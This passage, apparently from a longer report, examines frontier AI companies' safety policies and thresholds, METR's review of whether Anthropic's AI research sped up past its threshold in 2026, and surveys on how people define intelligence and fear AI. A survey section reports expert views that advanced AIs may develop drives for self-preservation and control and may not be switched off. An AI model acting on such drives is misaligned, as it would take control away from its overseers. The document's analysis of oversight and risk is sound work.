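- replacing the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
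- being able to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, in a system that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets;
- automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large research teams, including those working on AI itself.

The threshold for sabotage depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do.

Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. Its experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

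OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

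Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it tests for early warning signs so it has time to respond before a model reaches a level. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for its own governance bodies to review.

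### Changes since 2023

The companies have often revised these policies. Their critics include SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates such policies, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The reasons given for Anthropic's changes come mostly from the list of dated entries that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website.

| Date | Change | Company's reason | Objection |
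|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic rewords its thresholds and allows six months between tests instead of three | More flexibility and fewer rushed tests | SaferAI found the new wording less precise |
| March 2025 | Anthropic splits its AI research threshold into automating entry-level work and dramatic acceleration | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards | Both are hard to test |
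| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, and says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Its usage rules could deal with persuasion, and rivals might change the overall risk | One careless company could lower everyone's standards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | It called the revision minor | Greenblatt objected that it weakened the standard about a week before a model had to meet it |
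| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause whatever its rivals do | A lone pause might leave the least careful companies in front | Mowshowitz argued that no firm commitment remained |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that "double" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | The chosen meaning is much harder to reach |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for new weapons | To match the danger more closely | Outsiders cannot easily tell a better threshold from a laxer one |

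The most important decision came in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its safety policy. In October 2024 the company had repeated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

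Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one company stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept some commitments that apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

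Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", and feared that without procedures for a pause the company would no longer even consider one. Anthropic addressed part of this criticism in April, stating that it remained free to pause whenever it thought doing so was appropriate. But it had always been free to pause, and the old promise was valuable because it removed some of that freedom.

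The promise also gave companies a strong reason to improve their security early, since falling short could stop them from training their next model. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023, one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals and grades its own progress. Missing a goal could hurt its reputation but would not stop it from training its next model.

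### From wording to test

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much work lies between a sentence in a policy and a decision. Anthropic fears that faster AI research could make all the other dangers develop very quickly. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires that:

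- the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best extended period before such help;
- AI's part in the research is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

"Twice as fast" means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and better algorithms make it go three times as far, so the effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, which a company progressing twice as fast would have to achieve in one. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to supply a gain of 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which is three ordinary years of progress in algorithms (3 × 3 × 3).

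Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, labour has to become 3² = 9 times as productive for algorithms to improve three times as fast with the same computing power. She puts the necessary gain at between four and nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers use up the easier ideas first. She calls this estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. If the threshold had referred to productivity, as some readers thought before the April clarification, a doubling of productivity would have been a far lower bar.

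Testing for the threshold became harder as models improved. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research work, the lower of its two AI research thresholds at the time. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the evidence in a risk report that Anthropic issued that month. The evidence, much of it not public, included internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey about how staff used the models.

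In May METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier research had shown how badly people judge such things. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), even Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning that models did too well for the scores to be informative.

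METR's own tests face the same problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models succeed half the time at checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI is doubling the pace of research therefore has to measure that pace directly.

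### November 2026

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was therefore accurate, but less informative than "about two" would have been.

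METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

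METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

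The main public evidence was an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks.

| Calculation | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further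 acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable fear if the findings are correct, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted material, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

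Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it amended its prospectus twice in about two weeks. Zinner compares the three versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

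A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider the threshold crossed by Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to base the later statement on a forecast. Benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would always decide late. But a forecast is harder for others to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

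### What counts as dangerous

Disputes over definitions continue even when a policy names specific abilities, because someone still has to decide which abilities are dangerous and how much of each is too much. Two companies changed their lists of dangers in 2025 for reasons other than a disagreement about whether models were intelligent. OpenAI removed persuasion, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

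The companies also set different thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind has a level for AI that substantially accelerates progress from historical rates, but does not put a number on "substantially". Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, one sign of Critical self-improvement is a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Progress at METR's estimated rate would be close to Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's.

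Meanwhile, Anthropic's current policy no longer includes its lower threshold for AI research. The company rewrote the policy two weeks after saying that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model could automate entry-level research. It still says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. The change resembles the replacement of chess as a test of thought, but chess was replaced after a machine had clearly passed and the test's limits had become clear, while the research threshold became inconvenient before anyone had a clear result.

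Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its maker would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. In November Anthropic instead declared a threshold met even though it did not think any released model had crossed it. The softer policy may have made this easier, because a company that must stop work when it crosses a threshold has a strong reason to find that it hasn't. Microsoft once had a similar reason to dispute any claim that OpenAI had built AGI.

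Still, these disputes are narrower than the one over AGI. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a speed-up was 1.97 or slightly more than two, but they had agreed on what to measure. Better data could therefore settle their dispute, but not the one between Gary Marcus and Jensen Huang, who disagree about which definition of AGI to use.

### Earlier recognition and its consequences

METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's threshold just under four months before Anthropic announced that it had met it. A debate over AGI would probably have taken longer. Two months after Greg Brockman called Astra AGI, people still had no agreed test for the claim, so a company that had promised to act when it reached AGI would not have known whether it had to.

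METR's access to unreleased models mattered at least as much as the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The sale of shares may also have helped, because a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

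Recognising this threshold also led to less than it would have under the old policy. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a central record of all critical AI development, which its models would search for signs of trouble. It also promises risk reports with outside review. Another part of the policy requires full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic maintains that only its future models will cross it, the company could argue that this rule does not yet apply.

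At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive announced two steps that the company's policy did not require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

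## Surveys and experiments on definitions and the fear of AI

Anthropic's thresholds, OpenAI's charter and the EU's AI Act have dated versions that show when their definitions changed, but most people never write down what they mean by intelligence. Researchers have to use surveys or experiments to find out whether news about AI changes people's definitions, or whether those definitions affect how worried people are.

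### How people rate human attributes after reading about AI

While AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people often became defensive when they talked about it. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), an article from Stanford's business school, people kept bringing up what the program still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin suspected that people were changing their idea of what makes humans special, and tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023.

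They began with a list of 20 human attributes, divided into two groups:

- shared with AI: calculation, logic, following rules, prediction, language, communication, memory, face recognition, and the ability to sense heat and sound;
- distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, feeling happy and feeling love.

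A survey of 200 people supported the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, even computation, but the gap was small for the first group of attributes and large for the second.

In the main test, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes such as personality, morality and relationships. In further studies, Santoro and Monin checked whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and found that merely mentioning advances in AI had the same effect as the article.

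They had also expected the readers to rate logic, language and the other shared attributes as less important. Instead, they write in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the readers gave more importance to what AI seemed unable to do and did not change their ratings of the rest.

Santoro and Monin named their result "the AI effect", but it supports only part of what that term usually means. The critics Pamela McCorduck described stopped giving credit for an ability once a machine had it, but the participants in this study did not withdraw credit from any ability. They also rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can believe that love is essential to being human and still consider a loveless machine highly intelligent. Larry Tesler's explanation was that people discount what machines can do because they want to preserve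 a sense of human uniqueness. The result fits that motive better than it fits the discounting itself.

A shared attribute can still fall in rank when its own rating stays the same. Suppose a reader rates logic and relationships at 5 out of 7, and after reading an article about AI rates logic at 5 and relationships at 6. Logic now ranks second. Many such shifts over several decades might add up to the change McCorduck described, but a study in which people read one article cannot show this.

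Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT appeared. Chatbots now tell jokes and have something like a personality, so two of the ten distinctively human attributes seem less distinctive than they did. Repeating the study would be a good test of the full AI effect, because it would show whether people now consider humour less essential than the original participants did.

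### Replacing a robot part by part

People might never accept a machine as an equal, in part because they judge it by its origin. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2020) tested this in *The Eternal Robot* with a thought experiment. They asked 246 people to imagine surgeons replacing a human's parts one at a time with robotic parts that work equally well, and 235 people to imagine a robot acquiring human parts. There were 20 replacements, including legs, heart, memory, emotions and logical thinking. After each one, participants rated how much of the original humanness or robotness remained.

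After four parts were replaced, the human was only 49 per cent human. After all 20 were replaced, the human was 4 per cent human, but the former robot was still 18 per cent robotic. When Ullrich and colleagues asked why the transformation was incomplete, 34 per cent of those who had started with a robot gave a reason, compared with 12 per cent of those who had started with a human. The most common reason was that the robot had not come about naturally, while others said that a machine remains a machine no matter what anyone changes.

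Ullrich and colleagues conclude that people can hardly overcome the starting category. Their results support a milder conclusion, since the average participant considered the robot 82 per cent of the way to human. If the third of participants who gave a reason were the only ones who held back, they considered it about half human on average, while the rest considered it fully human. No performance could have satisfied that minority, just as none could have satisfied John Searle. Most of the participants were students or academics, and like Santoro and Monin's participants they were judging humanness rather than intelligence.

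Capable machines can lower people's view of other humans instead of raising it. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, machines with apparent emotional abilities led participants to judge other people as less human and to treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the machine seemed to have only cognitive abilities. When the machine had abilities no human has, participants instead contrasted people with machines.

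### "AI", "algorithm" and "computer program"

A company can usually choose among several accurate names for a product. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of that choice in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* They showed each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions, with no other information about the system. Participants then rated statements about it, such as that humans can control it or that it has intentions.

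Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as less controllable than a "computer", a "computer program" or even a "robot", and as more like a person than most of the other terms. The choice of term explained about 14 per cent of the variation in each of these ratings. But it had no significant effect on whether participants thought the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues warn that comparing every system with a human may have hidden some differences, because participants may have grouped all ten terms together as "not a human".

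In a second study, 622 people read about a system or a human manager that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated call centre staff from recordings. Participants thought the system was fairer and trusted it more when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". However, "sophisticated statistical model" improved ratings only in the call centre, and it got the worst ratings of all the terms for assigning maintenance work. Calling a product something other than AI therefore does not reliably reassure people.

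Of these experiments, the one by Langer and colleagues comes closest to the boundary-work of a company that calls its product a tool. They note that people could choose a term strategically, and they showed that the choice can affect trust. They didn't ask about danger. Believing that AI is hard to control is part of fearing a loss of control, but someone who believes it may still think harm is unlikely.

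### Two milestones 69 years apart

Expert forecasts of when machines will reach a given level of ability depend heavily on how the survey question describes that level. A 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers asked when machines would outperform people at every task and when they would be able to fully automate every occupation, two milestones that sound much alike. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares the median dates with those from a year earlier.

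| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| Difference | 104 years | 69 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, which would justify a later date. But the survey asked when occupations would become fully automatable, which depends on what machines could do, whether or not employers adopt them. Deployment also cannot explain why different framings of the same milestone moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them imagine.

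An official who saw only the first row would plan for the 2040s, while one who saw only the second could leave the planning to later generations. But both dates moved earlier within a year, so the definition affects the dates more than the direction of change. Sarma and colleagues also think definitions explain only some of the disagreement among experts. People with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk when they look at the same data.

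### The forecasting panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid vagueness by defining AGI in detail. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it describes a survey from April and May of that year. A system would count as AGI if it was on sale and met two conditions:

- it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks;
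- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

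These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century. Combining the experts' answers gives an overall chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance, which assumes it happens this century, reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 per cent.

The question is also about when the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of how people will use the word. If panellists became stricter as machines improved, the forecast date would move later even if progress had not slowed. The institute's own wording also varies somewhat. A footnote describes AGI as outperforming the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile but apparently allows more exceptions. A similar problem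 arose earlier, in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel. Critics objected to how the institute had presented answers to a question about what other people would conclude, and it revised its report.

Narrower questions are easier to check because they don't require agreement on what intelligence is. The panel also predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and the medians fell between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed that the forecasts had been cautious.

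The group on the panel that expected the slowest progress in AI was also the least optimistic about its effects. Members of the public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2037, while experts said 2030 and superforecasters 2028. Only 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. These results count against the idea that people stay calm about AI mainly by belittling its abilities.

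### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. He defined AGI for all of them as a system better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, and asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Five of the statements form two clusters of belief.

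| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
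| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Experts who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with all three, which Field calls the view of AI as a controllable tool. Those who agreed with one of the last two also tended to agree with the other, which he calls the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The first statement is very close to Arthur Samuel's 1960 reply to Norbert Wiener, and more than a third of these experts still accepted it.

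But the groups disagreed more about whether people could stop a machine than about what a machine is. Safety researchers scored about a third of a point higher than academics on whether machines will develop drives of their own, and more than a point and a half lower on whether people could switch them off. Wiener had thought an off switch inadequate even for a machine with no will. The two camps also overlap. 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions.

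Field found that experts who knew less about safety research were less worried. Only 21 per cent were familiar or fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with the term had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, but it is just as plausible that being worried leads people to read about safety. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and worried more, which may have strengthened the correlation.

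The survey did include an experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Each participant read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to show that the reading had any effect. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The response rate was about 10 per cent, so the results also can't be used to estimate how common each view is among AI researchers in general.

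### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its employees and to American adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Among the staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then, but only 5 per cent of American workers thought so about their own jobs.

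The 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults surveyed had similar views of what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum. They disagreed about how fast it would improve. Their agreement on current abilities counts against the idea that the public is unprepared because it refuses to admit what machines have achieved. The survey asked about abilities, though, so people could have credited AI with all of them and still denied that it was intelligent.

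Sacher and colleagues also found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The staff and the public seem to reason alike about jobs but start from different expectations. Those expectations probably come partly from experience. Among people who used AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of the public. But Anthropic's employees also chose to work for an AI company and stood to gain from its success. A comparison with programmers at companies that don't make AI would help show how much of the gap comes from using the technology and how much from believing in it.

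### What people are afraid of

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and their unease hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how they felt about AI's growing use in daily life. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, compared with 50 and 10 per cent a year earlier.

Americans' most common fears about AI do not require a machine to be generally intelligent. A narrow program can put a translator out of work, for example. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64 per cent feared job losses and 56 per cent feared that people would come to depend on AI to think for them. Another widespread worry does concern the human uniqueness that Santoro and Monin studied. In a May 2026 Elon University poll, described in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson,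 2026), 64 per cent chose the statement that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing us in most tasks, while 36 per cent chose the opposite statement, that it will free us to find greater purpose.

Experts differ on which AI risks concern them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent. "Dangerous capabilities" and the loss of a shared sense of reality each received 21.6 per cent.

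### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Some AI ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. If so, a definition that makes AI sound like a future superintelligence could delay people's recognition of present dangers. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

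Participants were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

Worries about extinction and about documented harms may still compete inside institutions. People answering a questionnaire can say they are very worried about both, but a research funder with one grant to award has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. That argument needs its own evidence, such as grants or staff that moved from one subject to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025)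 questions one version of it, in which talk of extinction generates hype and investment that then distract people. ChatGPT might instead have caused both the investment and the fear.

### An experiment still to be done

None of these studies tested whether changing a person's definition of intelligence changes their estimate of AI risk. Santoro and Monin varied the news and measured people's ideas of humanity. Langer and colleagues varied the name of a system and measured trust, fairness and control. Field measured beliefs about risk but gave everyone the same definition of AGI.

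Researchers could combine surveys and experiments by showing every participant the same record of what a machine has done, then randomly dividing them into three groups. They could tell one group that intelligence means performing well at many tasks, tell another that it means conscious understanding, and give the third no definition. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the machine will cause particular kinds of harm within ten years. If 30 per cent of people given one definition would call the machine a serious danger, compared with 35 per cent of those given the other, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

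In an experiment on whether definitions of intelligence affect fear of AI, the choice of harms would matter as much as the size of the groups. A definition might well change people's estimates of the chance that a machine will seize power but not their estimates for bank fraud, since many people connect seizing power with having a mind. The experimenters would also have to check whether participants had accepted the definition or merely read it. Ordinary surveys can't show whether a definition affects people's fear, because people who are already afraid of a machine may call it intelligent for that reason.
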